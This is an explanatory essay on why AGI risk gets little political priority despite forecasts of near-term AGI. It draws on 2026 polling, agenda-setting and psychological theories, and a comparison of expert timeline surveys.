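# Why AGI Risk Ranks Low in Politics Despite Forecasts of Near-Term AGI

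## What stays low, and how it is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Forecasters define it differently, but many expect it within about a decade. Some researchers and heads of AI companies think it could lead to a catastrophe. Few voters rank that danger among the issues that decide their vote, and governments have passed few laws aimed at it.

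American polling from late 2026 shows a gap between concern about AI and its influence on votes. In a poll of adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC before the November midterms, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). A week after the vote, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a webinar that AI had been "literally the bottom option", at 1 percent, among the things that drove people's votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports his remark but not the question's wording or the sample size, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution.

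The two results look hard to reconcile, mostly because people use both "attention" and "AI" to mean several different things.

### AGI risk, and AI as an issue

AGI risk is the chance that AGI or superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The catastrophe could come from misuse, such as someone using a very capable system to design a weapon, or from a war between states, fought over the technology or with it. It could also come from loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people have no reliable way to regain control. A faulty system that an engineer can still switch off does not count as loss of control, however much damage it does first. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually given as a median year or a probability by some date.

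Much of the political argument about AI concerns other matters: jobs, children, fraud and data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Data centres were the most prominent of these in the 2026 campaign. Voters decided 41 local ballot contests about them that November, and the side opposing development won 40. People mostly give local reasons for their opposition. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent of whom opposed data centres in their own community. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent the quality of life nearby, 10 percent utility costs and 13 percent a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Any fear of losing control of advanced AI is most likely included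 in that 13 percent, along with a lot of more ordinary suspicion.

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) also reports a rise in worry about work, with 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Opinion about technology has changed, but opinion about AGI risk may not have, since workers can expect to lose their jobs to software that does exactly what its owner tells it to do.

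Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) show that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good also tend to oppose a data centre in their community. But "harm" can mean anything from a higher electricity bill to human extinction, so the correlation doesn't show which harm these voters fear. Some people have more than one of these fears. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, said his number one concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which machines set out to kill people, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. A poll that asked only for his greatest worry would record just his concern about jobs.

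AI can rise as a political issue while AGI risk does not. Any count of speeches, bills or poll answers that mention "AI" will mix the two unless researchers separate them.

### Attention, concern, salience and action

Attention, in the strict sense, is how much the press, legislatures and the public talk about an issue. Researchers measure it by counting news stories, speeches, hearings or bills that contain a chosen term. These counts depend heavily on the term. A search for "AI" will include stories about chatbots in schools, and a search for "superintelligence" will miss speeches about machines escaping human control that don't use the word. Pollsters can also ask people what they have heard. In Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026), 67 percent of likely voters said in August that they had heard at least a good amount about the construction of AI data centres,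 up 17 points from May.

Concern is the share of people who say they worry about an issue when a pollster asks about it directly. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults said in July 2026 that they were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. A direct question brings the issue to mind for people who might not have thought of it that week, and they can say they are worried about it without giving up any other worry. The wording also matters a lot. The AP-NORC question about human control comes close to the subject of AGI risk, but it measures how important people think it is that government prevent a loss of control, not how likely they think one is. People can consider prevention very important even if they think a loss of control is unlikely.

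Salience, or priority, is how much an issue counts when people must choose among issues. Pollsters try to measure it in several ways, which differ in how much they require respondents to choose.

The least demanding measure is a rating. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh of 16 issues. Respondents could give the top rating to as many issues as they liked. The shares for the 16 issues add up to 823 percent, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. Journalists who report such a figure alone make an issue sound more decisive than it was.

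A stricter method is to offer a list of issues and allow one choice, but what is on the list can determine the result. In its August survey, Cygnal asked which of 11 issues should be the top priority for Congress, and AI was not among them. A voter who cared only about AI would have had to pick another issue or answer "unsure".

Pollsters can avoid that problem by offering no list. George Gallup began asking Americans about 90 years ago to name the most important problem facing the country, and his firm still does, according to Newsbomb's *Gallup*, a Greek news report. People answer in their own words, so they can raise issues that no pollster thought to include. But somebody must then sort the answers into categories, and a reply such as "robots taking our jobs" could reasonably go under the economy or under AI. Answers also tend to bunch around a few familiar subjects. The Lithuanian newspaper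 Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai* reports that when Pew asked voters an open question about what they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss, 29 percent named economic problems and 9 percent named ethics in government, the next most common answer.

Action means the laws governments pass, the money they spend, and the agencies they set up and staff. It is the easiest of the four to verify, but perhaps also to misread. A bill that a legislator introduces and then drops counts as attention rather than action. A law against fraudulent deepfakes (realistic fake images, voices or video) is action on AI, but it does almost nothing about loss of control.

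These four can be high or low in almost any combination. Legislatures regularly act on technical matters that hardly any voter could name, and voters can worry for years about a problem without any legislature acting on it. The claim that AGI risk gets little attention may therefore be true in one sense and false in another at the same time.

### How 70 percent and 1 percent can both be true

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 voters, a pollster asks everyone whether AI could one day escape human control and do great harm, and 700 say yes. She then asks which single issue decided their vote. Of the 700 worried voters, 400 name prices, 180 name healthcare, 110 name immigration and 10 name AI. None of the other 300 names AI. The pollster can correctly report both that 70 percent of voters fear AI and that 1 percent voted on it, because a voter can fear AI and still vote on another issue.

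Suppose next that, after a frightening year, AI rises from sixth to second among the concerns of the 690 worried voters who had named something else. The choose-one result would still be 1 percent, because only first choices count. Even a large rise doesn't change the result until AI overtakes the price of food.

Real polls show the same pattern for issues that are clearly not neglected. Abortion has divided American politics for half a century, and 46 percent of registered voters in Pew's ratings called it very important to their vote, two points more than for AI. Yet in Cygnal's August survey, only about 1 percent chose it as the top priority for Congress. Similarly, 45 percent of Pew's respondents called gun policy very important, while about 2 percent of Cygnal's chose gun control. Healthcare, which 68 percent of Pew's voters rated very important, drew only 6 percent when Gallup asked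 its open question in October 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN’s Data Guru Stunned by Americans’ Shift on the Economy*. The comparison is rough because the polls differ in date, wording and sample, but those differences are unlikely to explain gaps this large on their own. A score of 1 percent on a choose-one question is therefore weak evidence that people do not care about an issue, but much better evidence that the issue by itself moved few votes.

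The same reasoning makes another midterm result much less surprising. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called data centres a major or even crucial factor in their vote for Congress. That is far above Buchanan's 1 percent, but the exit poll was about data centres rather than AI in general, and it let voters call any number of things crucial. In another survey of midterm voters, described in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026), more than half called government corruption crucial, and only slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living. Trish also advises care with exit polls because of their methodological limits.

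An issue helps a voter choose between two candidates only if she sees a difference between them on it, which is another reason a worried voter might not name AI as what drove her vote. In Pew's July survey, 51 percent of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Someone in that group could fear a loss of control more than anything else and still have no reason to base her vote on it.

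A local ballot measure removes both obstacles because it puts a single question to voters, with a clear yes or no. In that respect it is more like a pollster's direct question than an election for Congress. This probably explains part of why opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests in the same month that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes. It also means that an issue with low salience in general elections can still hurt politicians, because it may return as a ballot measure, where voters' concern alone can be enough to decide the result.

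### Whose attention

"The public" usually means whoever a pollster sampled. Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026) describes a survey of 5,062 adults, including 3,917 registered voters. Pew's October ratings come only from the registered voters in that survey. Cygnal interviews likely voters, and exit polls cover people who voted. Many adults don't vote in midterm elections, so these groups can hold different views, and a gap of a few points between two polls may only reflect who was sampled.

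Elites are people whose positions give them unusual influence over what others hear or what governments do, such as senior politicians, company heads, editors and prominent scientists. The policy community is a narrower and less visible group of officials, legislators, staff, advisers and think-tank experts who shape decisions in a particular field. It includes, for example, a little-known senator's aide who drafts an AI bill.

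The explanation for AGI risk's low rank depends on which of these groups ranks it low. If voters are worried and the policy community is not, the explanation must be what experts and officials believe or what they hear from industry. If the policy community is also worried but still does nothing, the more likely explanations are fear of looking foolish, lack of time, or the absence of a proposal that could pass.

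### Agendas, frames and the Overton window

In political science, agenda setting is the process that determines which problems government seriously considers. Officials and legislatures have limited time, so a well-known problem may never reach the stage where anyone weighs a solution. Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect stands out. For example, a campaigner can describe the same data centre as a drain on the town's water, a threat to office jobs or a step towards machines that nobody controls, and each description will bring different people to a public meeting.

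The Overton window is the range of policy positions that a politician can hold without being thought extreme. According to the Mackinac Center for Public Policy's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the free-market think tank, developed the idea in the mid-1990s to explain to potential donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on laws could influence policy. He called it the "Window of Political Possibilities". He arranged the possible policies on an issue along a line from the least government interference to the most. Politicians can safely support only part of that line at any time, but research and persuasion can shift which part. After Overton died in 2003, his colleague Joseph Lehman built a presentation around the idea, and Lehman (2009) recalls that he and others at the center named it after Overton.

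Positions on AI policy might range from no special rules, through mandatory accident reporting and government tests before a system's release, to a ban on building superintelligence. The Overton window applies to these positions rather than to AI as a topic. A senator may be able to talk about AI every day, and even about extinction, but still look eccentric for voting for the ban.

Overton's definition of the window is more useful here than the broader popular one, which covers whatever people can say in polite company. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes a definition in which the limits depend on what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election". The window therefore depends on politicians' beliefs about voters, which can be wrong. A politician who has seen only the concern polls may conclude that strict rules on AI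 are safe to support, while another who has seen only the 1 percent may conclude that they are not worth the trouble.

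## Theories of why known dangers stay off the agenda

Decades before AGI became a political subject, political scientists began asking why governments neglect known problems. They developed their theories mostly from American cases such as pollution, smoking, nuclear power and health care. Applying those theories to a danger that has not yet happened takes some inference, so when a prediction fails, the inference may be wrong rather than the theory.

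### Attention that rises and fades

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that American public attention seldom stays on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem remains unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. At first, experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public takes little notice. Then dramatic events alarm the public, and people become confident that society can fix the problem quickly. Next, they learn how much a solution would cost and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of them, as smog comes from cars they want to own. Interest then declines as people get discouraged, avoid the subject because it feels threatening, or get bored, and a newer issue draws attention away. Finally, the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before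 the public discovered it, and the agencies that government created at the peak tend to survive.

Downs thought that problems which go through the cycle share three traits to some degree. They directly harm only a minority, they result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting or have stopped being so. AGI risk only partly fits this list. AI does benefit many users and some powerful companies, but no AGI catastrophe has happened yet, and one might harm everyone. Films have made the subject exciting for decades, but there is no nightly television footage of it, as there was of the American riots of the 1960s.

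If Downs is right, attention to AGI risk should jump after a frightening event, then fall once people hear what they would have to give up to slow AI, even if the danger has not changed. Downs also observed that conditions are usually worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards. AGI risk, however, may grow as systems improve, so new incidents could restart the cycle before attention has settled.

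Downs did not say how long any stage lasts, so a defender of the theory can always say that the decline is still to come. A fair test needs a deadline set in advance. Gupta (2015) notes in *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"* that Downs concentrated on domestic policy, particularly the environment. AGI risk also involves rivalry between states, which might keep officials interested after the public loses interest.

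### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon developed his theory while studying federal policy on health care and transport, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*. His 1984 book set out what scholars now call the multiple streams framework. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, trace the framework to an earlier model of organisations in which people have little time, unclear preferences and changing colleagues.

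Kingdon distinguished three streams. The problem stream holds the issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds ideas and draft solutions, which experts and officials may have worked on for years. The political stream includes the national mood and other political conditions that affect what leaders will take up. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join all three. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for the people who join the streams, may spend years promoting a proposal before a suitable problem comes along.

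Kingdon's theory predicts that a shock alone will not produce a law on AGI risk, and that the content of any law will depend heavily on which proposals were ready. An AI accident might convince Congress that loss of control is a real problem, but Congress could still miss the chance to act if nobody had drafted a workable bill or if party leaders saw no gain in passing one. A senator with a finished bill on children's chatbots might also present it as the answer to the accident, and Congress might pass that instead.

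An analyst can use Kingdon's framework to explain almost any outcome afterwards, by saying that the streams joined if a bill passed or that one was missing if it failed. DeLeo and his co-authors found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the literature on the framework, but only 334 that applied it by their criteria. They also repeat an earlier complaint that scholars use Kingdon's terms without shared definitions. Testing the framework on the surges of 2023 and 2026 would require evidence of which bills and allies existed before each shock.

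Getting an issue onto the agenda is also only one step toward a law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses "adoption" to mean that one idea has prevailed over competing ideas and become formal policy.

### Long stability, then sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones tried to explain why American policy in a field often barely changes for decades and then changes very fast. Their theory is usually called punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

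They attribute the quiet periods to what they call policy monopolies. A policy monopoly has an institutional structure that limits who can take part in decisions, and a supporting idea that hardly anyone in politics would oppose, such as progress, economic growth or independence from foreign powers. Insiders tell outsiders that the questions are too technical for them. While the monopoly's image stays favourable, the system has negative feedback, meaning that disturbances shrink. For example, when a critic gets a hearing, the experts reply and little changes.

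The monopoly weakens when people who had no interest in the subject start to see it differently. Committees and agencies that had ignored the subject claim authority over it, and their activity draws in others. Small disturbances now grow, a process called positive feedback. Campaigners only need to interest people who were not involved before, not convert their opponents.

AI has had the kind of favourable image that Jones and Baumgartner describe, as a source of growth and of strength against foreign rivals. It is less clear whether a policy monopoly exists, because they note that monopolies often fail to form when parties and major social groups disagree, and Americans already argue openly about AI. If one does exist, AGI policy should change little for years and then change quickly and substantially as more institutions come to treat AI as a danger.

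Downs would also expect a surge in public interest, but his theory differs from Jones and Baumgartner's mostly on the results. Downs expected interest to fade with the problem largely unresolved, although new agencies would remain. Jones and Baumgartner argue that a wave of enthusiasm can create institutions that shape policy for decades. Researchers can distinguish the theories by checking how much law and staffing remain after news coverage stops.

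Neither theory predicts when a danger will reach the agenda. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (Jones and Baumgartner 2006) describes stability as the normal condition of most policy areas, so a long quiet period is not evidence against the theory. Steady growth in AI law, in small steps that follow public attention, would be evidence against it.

### Issues that nobody raises

Researchers often study power by looking at who wins open disputes. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this misses half of the subject. People also use power when they draw on a community's values, myths and procedures to keep politics to "safe" issues. Bachrach and Baratz called this nondecision-making.

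A committee chair can keep a danger off the agenda by never scheduling a hearing. Or a senator's aide may think a limit on superintelligence deserves discussion but say nothing because she expects her colleagues to laugh. In either case, the public record contains no proposal, argument or refusal.

But the record would look the same if the aide thought the idea was bad. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for confused terms and for an approach that does not help empirical research. For example, it faults them for not separating covert control from what political scientists call the mobilisation of bias, in which institutions and shared beliefs favour some issues without anyone arranging it. A lobbyist who quietly persuades a committee chair to cancel a hearing is exercising covert control. Under the mobilisation of bias, no one has to persuade the chair, because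 everyone on the committee already thinks of AGI as science fiction.

Researchers can test the theory by comparing private opinions with public ones. If it is right about AGI risk, officials should express more worry in anonymous surveys and interviews than in speeches. Once a few respected people speak openly and suffer little for it, many others should quickly follow. If officials are as unconcerned in private as in public, the theory explains little about why AGI risk ranks low.

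### How people judge a danger they have never seen

Psychologists offer a different explanation, that people neglect AGI risk because of how they think about danger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply several such psychological mechanisms to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They write as campaigners who want the public to press for AI rules, and they conclude that warning of extinction is a poor way to persuade people to do so.

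Availability is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People can remember floods and wars but not an AGI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues offer some evidence from online searches. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news spread of the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, despite open letters and an international summit. This fits availability, but it is a single episode, and parents' sympathy or the amount of coverage could also explain it.

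Insensitivity to scale means that concern rises much less than the number of victims does. In an American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. If people judge AI in the same way, the possible death of billions will not make AGI risk a much higher priority than an accident that might kill thousands. However, a study of payments to save birds is weak evidence of how people judge the risk of human extinction.

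People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI systems can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After three years, they will be able to do 64-hour tasks. Someone who saw the length rise from one hour to two, and expected it to keep rising by an hour every six months, would predict seven-hour tasks. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that even highly educated people who know about this error make it, but that research concerns growth in general rather than AI. The bias should matter less to people who accept an expert's date for AGI, because the expert has already done the extrapolation.

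The last of these mechanisms is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people made anxious by reminders of death defend their existing view of the world and dismiss the message. Trippenbach and colleagues take this from general psychology too. When they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, extinction was the weakest of six themes, but the test only ranked the messages and could not show which mechanism produced the ranking.

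Other results count against a strong version of the death account. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Estimates changed more among people who had known less about the subject. The audience had chosen to attend, which makes them unusual, but they did not dismiss the message. Stories of future catastrophe also raised concern in an experiment with more than 10,000 people, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, although present harms worried participants more.

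The success of campaigns against nuclear weapons is also hard to explain under the death account. Campaigners talked about mass death constantly, yet they built large movements and won treaties. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people then remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is a reasonable answer, but it explains the campaigns' success mostly by memory and personal experience, and very little by fear of death.

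Any psychological account must also explain why people who say they are worried still rank the danger low. The availability heuristic explains this fairly well, because little in ordinary life reminds people of AGI risk when they are not being surveyed about it.

### Whether expert agreement raises concern

Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model in 2015, in research on climate change. They suggested that what people believe about expert agreement affects their other beliefs. In their model, people who are told that 97 percent of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet raise their estimate of scientific agreement, then become more convinced and more worried, and finally support public action more.

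Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people respond to scientific evidence, reanalysed the 2015 experiment and argued that those who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Van der Linden and colleagues later reported that their original pattern held in a larger sample. The dispute is partly about method, because experimenters can randomly choose who sees a message but not whose belief in expert agreement changes. The people whose belief changes most may be easier to persuade of everything. Kahan has also argued that people resist experts whose conclusions clash with their political group's position. That may be a smaller obstacle for AI, since about half of Americans say they agree with neither party on it.

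Researchers have tested the model on AI, but to increase support rather than fear. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research indirectly, by raising perceived agreement, which in turn raised favourable beliefs and hope. This suggests that the mechanism can work for AI, but not that news of agreement about danger would raise fear.

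There may also be less expert agreement to report on AGI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Campaigners and their opponents could therefore both cite the survey truthfully, one side for the large majority and the other for the split. Reporting expert opinion could even lower concern, since *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that experts saw less risk in AI than the public did.

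The model predicts that people who thought experts disagreed about the danger of AGI will worry more about it if they learn that experts agree. It doesn't predict that they will then rank AGI above the cost of living.

### A House member who believes the forecast

A legislator can neglect AGI risk without having any of these biases. Suppose a member of the House of Representatives has time for one major bill in her two-year term and fully believes a forecast that gives a 15 percent chance of AGI within that term. The 15 percent figure and the one-bill limit are invented.

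A bill on drug prices would raise her chance of re-election by 4 percentage points, whether or not AGI arrives. A bill on AGI risk would raise it by 1 point if AGI does not arrive, because most of her voters rank other issues first. If AGI does arrive, she will look far-sighted and gain 10 points. The expected gain from the AGI bill is therefore:

(0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 10) = 2.35 points

She chooses drug prices. It also seems to her that she would lose little by waiting on AGI, since there is an 85 percent chance that she can return to it next term with newer forecasts. The choice would look much worse if she thought rules had to be in place before AGI arrived.

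If the chance of AGI doubled to 30 percent, the AGI bill would be worth 3.7 points to her, still less than 4. She would switch only if the chance passed 33 percent. But if more voters cared about the subject, so that the bill gained her 3 points instead of 1 in a term without AGI, its expected value would be 4.05 points at the original 15 percent, and she would switch. She would also switch if she would lose more than 11 points for having done nothing when AGI arrived, but voters rarely single out one of 435 members for a bill she did not write.

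The length of her term matters too. If the chance of AGI is 15 percent in every two-year period, it is about 39 percent over a senator's six-year term. A newly elected senator with the same rewards would expect about 4.5 points from the AGI bill, and would choose it.

All this assumes that she cares only about re-election. Suppose she also believes that AGI, if it arrives, has a 10 percent chance of killing all 340 million Americans. Her bill has a 2 percent chance of passing and would cut that danger by a tenth. On those numbers, it saves 10,200 lives on average. A drug bill that would save 2,000 lives and has a 20 percent chance of passing saves 400 on average. Waiting then makes sense for her career but is hard to defend by her own beliefs, unless she distrusts such a long chain of guesses or expects a much better chance of passing the bill later.

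### What each theory predicts

The theories disagree most about what happens after a shock, and about what officials think in private.

| Theory | Prediction for AGI risk | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Attention jumps after an event, then fades as people learn the costs | Attention stays near its peak for years without new incidents |
| Multiple streams | A shock leads to law only if a bill and political support are ready | Major laws follow shocks with no proposal prepared |
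| Punctuated equilibrium | Little change for years, then a large and lasting one | Law grows steadily in small steps |
| Nondecision-making | Officials worry more in private than in public | Private and public views match |
| Availability | Priority rises after vivid, memorable harm | Forecasts alone raise priority as much |
| Insensitivity to scale | Larger death tolls add little concern | Concern rises in proportion to the toll |
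| Underestimated exponential growth | People who extrapolate for themselves expect AGI later than forecasters do | Their dates match the forecasts |
| Avoidance of death | People dismiss warnings of extinction | Such warnings raise concern, and it lasts |
| Gateway belief | Learning that experts agree on the danger raises concern | Perceived agreement rises and concern does not |
| Electoral calculation | Legislators respond more to voters' priorities than to shorter timelines | Legislators act on new forecasts while voters' priorities stay the same |

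## Expert forecasts of AGI and of its dangers

A real legislator would face conflicting forecasts, unlike the imaginary House member who chose drug prices over AGI, who had one forecast and trusted it. Forecasters' median dates for AGI range from about 2030 to 2050, or almost 2100 under one wording of the question. Experts put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from nearly zero to nearly certain. How badly politicians are neglecting AGI depends partly on which of these forecasters and experts they should believe.

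### How near forecasters think AGI is

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events in many fields). In April and May 2026 the institute asked how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent. The median answer for when this would happen, if it does, was 2050.

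The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives this century, a condition that is easy to overlook but changes the median date. If the chance of AGI this century is 80 percent, a conditional 50 percent by 2050 is only 40 percent overall. An even chance overall requires a conditional 62.5 percent, which is halfway between the experts' 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Their unconditional median would then be about 2057. This is a rough figure, because it combines medians from separate questions.

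The panellists were also predicting one another's opinions, which is not quite the same as predicting AGI. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, found an error in how the institute had reported an earlier question of this kind, and the institute revised its report.

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. The researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers are the oldest in the comparison below.

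The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review, and the human authors checked and revised it. Its figures for AI Impacts' 2023 survey match those in the survey's original paper.

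The AI Futures Project publishes detailed models and scenarios of AI progress. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known forecaster, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its timelines then shortened slightly. The group also forecasts a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

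The last group consists of people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks. In February 2026, 59 of them answered a survey before a small summit, and their median date for AGI was 2033.

| Forecasters | When they answered | What counts as AGI | Median | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | April–May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of those tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 | Only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
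| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio: 1,580 published researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted, at least in the 2023 wording |
| Metaculus, via Sarma and colleagues: users of the site | Early 2026 | Criteria that the site can check, a lower bar than many definitions | About 2033 | AGI must meet the site's own criteria |
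| AI Futures Project, via Sarma and colleagues: Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2025 | The group's model uses AI that matches the best professionals at virtually all mental tasks | About 2030 | One person's estimate |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could fully automate over 90 percent of roles in the 2025 economy, manual work included | 2033 | Automation must be feasible, but employers need not have adopted it |

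An American senator elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033. If the safety leaders are right, AGI has about an even chance of arriving by then. The expert panel's conditional median falls in what would be the senator's fourth term, although the panel's figures imply about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, when a second term would end. Ignoring AGI until the next election therefore looks much worse under the safety leaders' forecast than under the panel's.

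Most of these forecasts have moved closer over time. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, which doesn't fit well with the sceptical view that AGI is always about 20 years away. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions that supports the sceptical view. It found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, but it used a small dataset.

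Some evidence also suggests that the expert panel underestimates near-term progress. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a system can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The panel's median expert predicted that the best system would reach 3 hours and 24 minutes by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR listed a system at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is only one measure, and a forecaster who is wrong about it could still be right about 2050 if the hardest part of reaching AGI comes late.

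### How much comes from definitions

Forecasters often predict different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, when products and workplaces widely use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, for example, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades.

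Even surveys that use the same term can define it differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and its respondents gave an even chance of it by around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts uses the term for machines that beat people at every task, and its latest median forecast is 2042. The later group expects a much harder achievement at about the same time, so expert opinion has changed more than the similar dates suggest.

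These differences also affect policy advice. Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 wargames in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. A legislator who asks about "AGI" may therefore get conflicting advice from people who agree about the technology.

One large gap is harder to explain by definitions. When AI Impacts asked when every task would become automatable, the median answer was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about fully automating every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap in the 2023 round, between 2047 and 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do.

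Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines, but Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues report when occupations could be automated, whether or not businesses do so. AI Impacts itself says the reason for the gap is unclear. The most likely explanation is that many respondents have no settled date in mind, and that "every occupation" makes them think of different obstacles than "every task" does. If so, the median forecasts are much less precise than giving them to the nearest year implies.

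### Where forecasters disagree about progress

Differences in definition also don't explain why the safety leaders' median is 17 years earlier than the expert panel's. The safety leaders' definition requires only 90 percent of roles rather than every occupation, but it includes manual jobs, which the panel's leaves out. The AI Impacts definition is stricter than the panel's on almost every point, since machines must also do physical tasks and cost less than people. Its respondents still gave an earlier median than the panel, even though they answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026. The panel's requirement that most members agree may add a few years, but much of the difference probably comes from who answered.

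Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was, by 2040, to solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famously difficult problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts said 81 percent or more, and another quarter said 30 percent or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

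Much of the disagreement is about whether companies can reach AGI by training systems like today's with more computing power and data. Those who think they can point out that performance has improved predictably with scale for years. Others, such as the AI scientist Yann LeCun, argue that language models lack an internal model of how the world works and cannot plan well, so researchers will need new methods. In Field's survey of AI experts, 27 percent agreed that existing approaches to machine learning can produce AGI.

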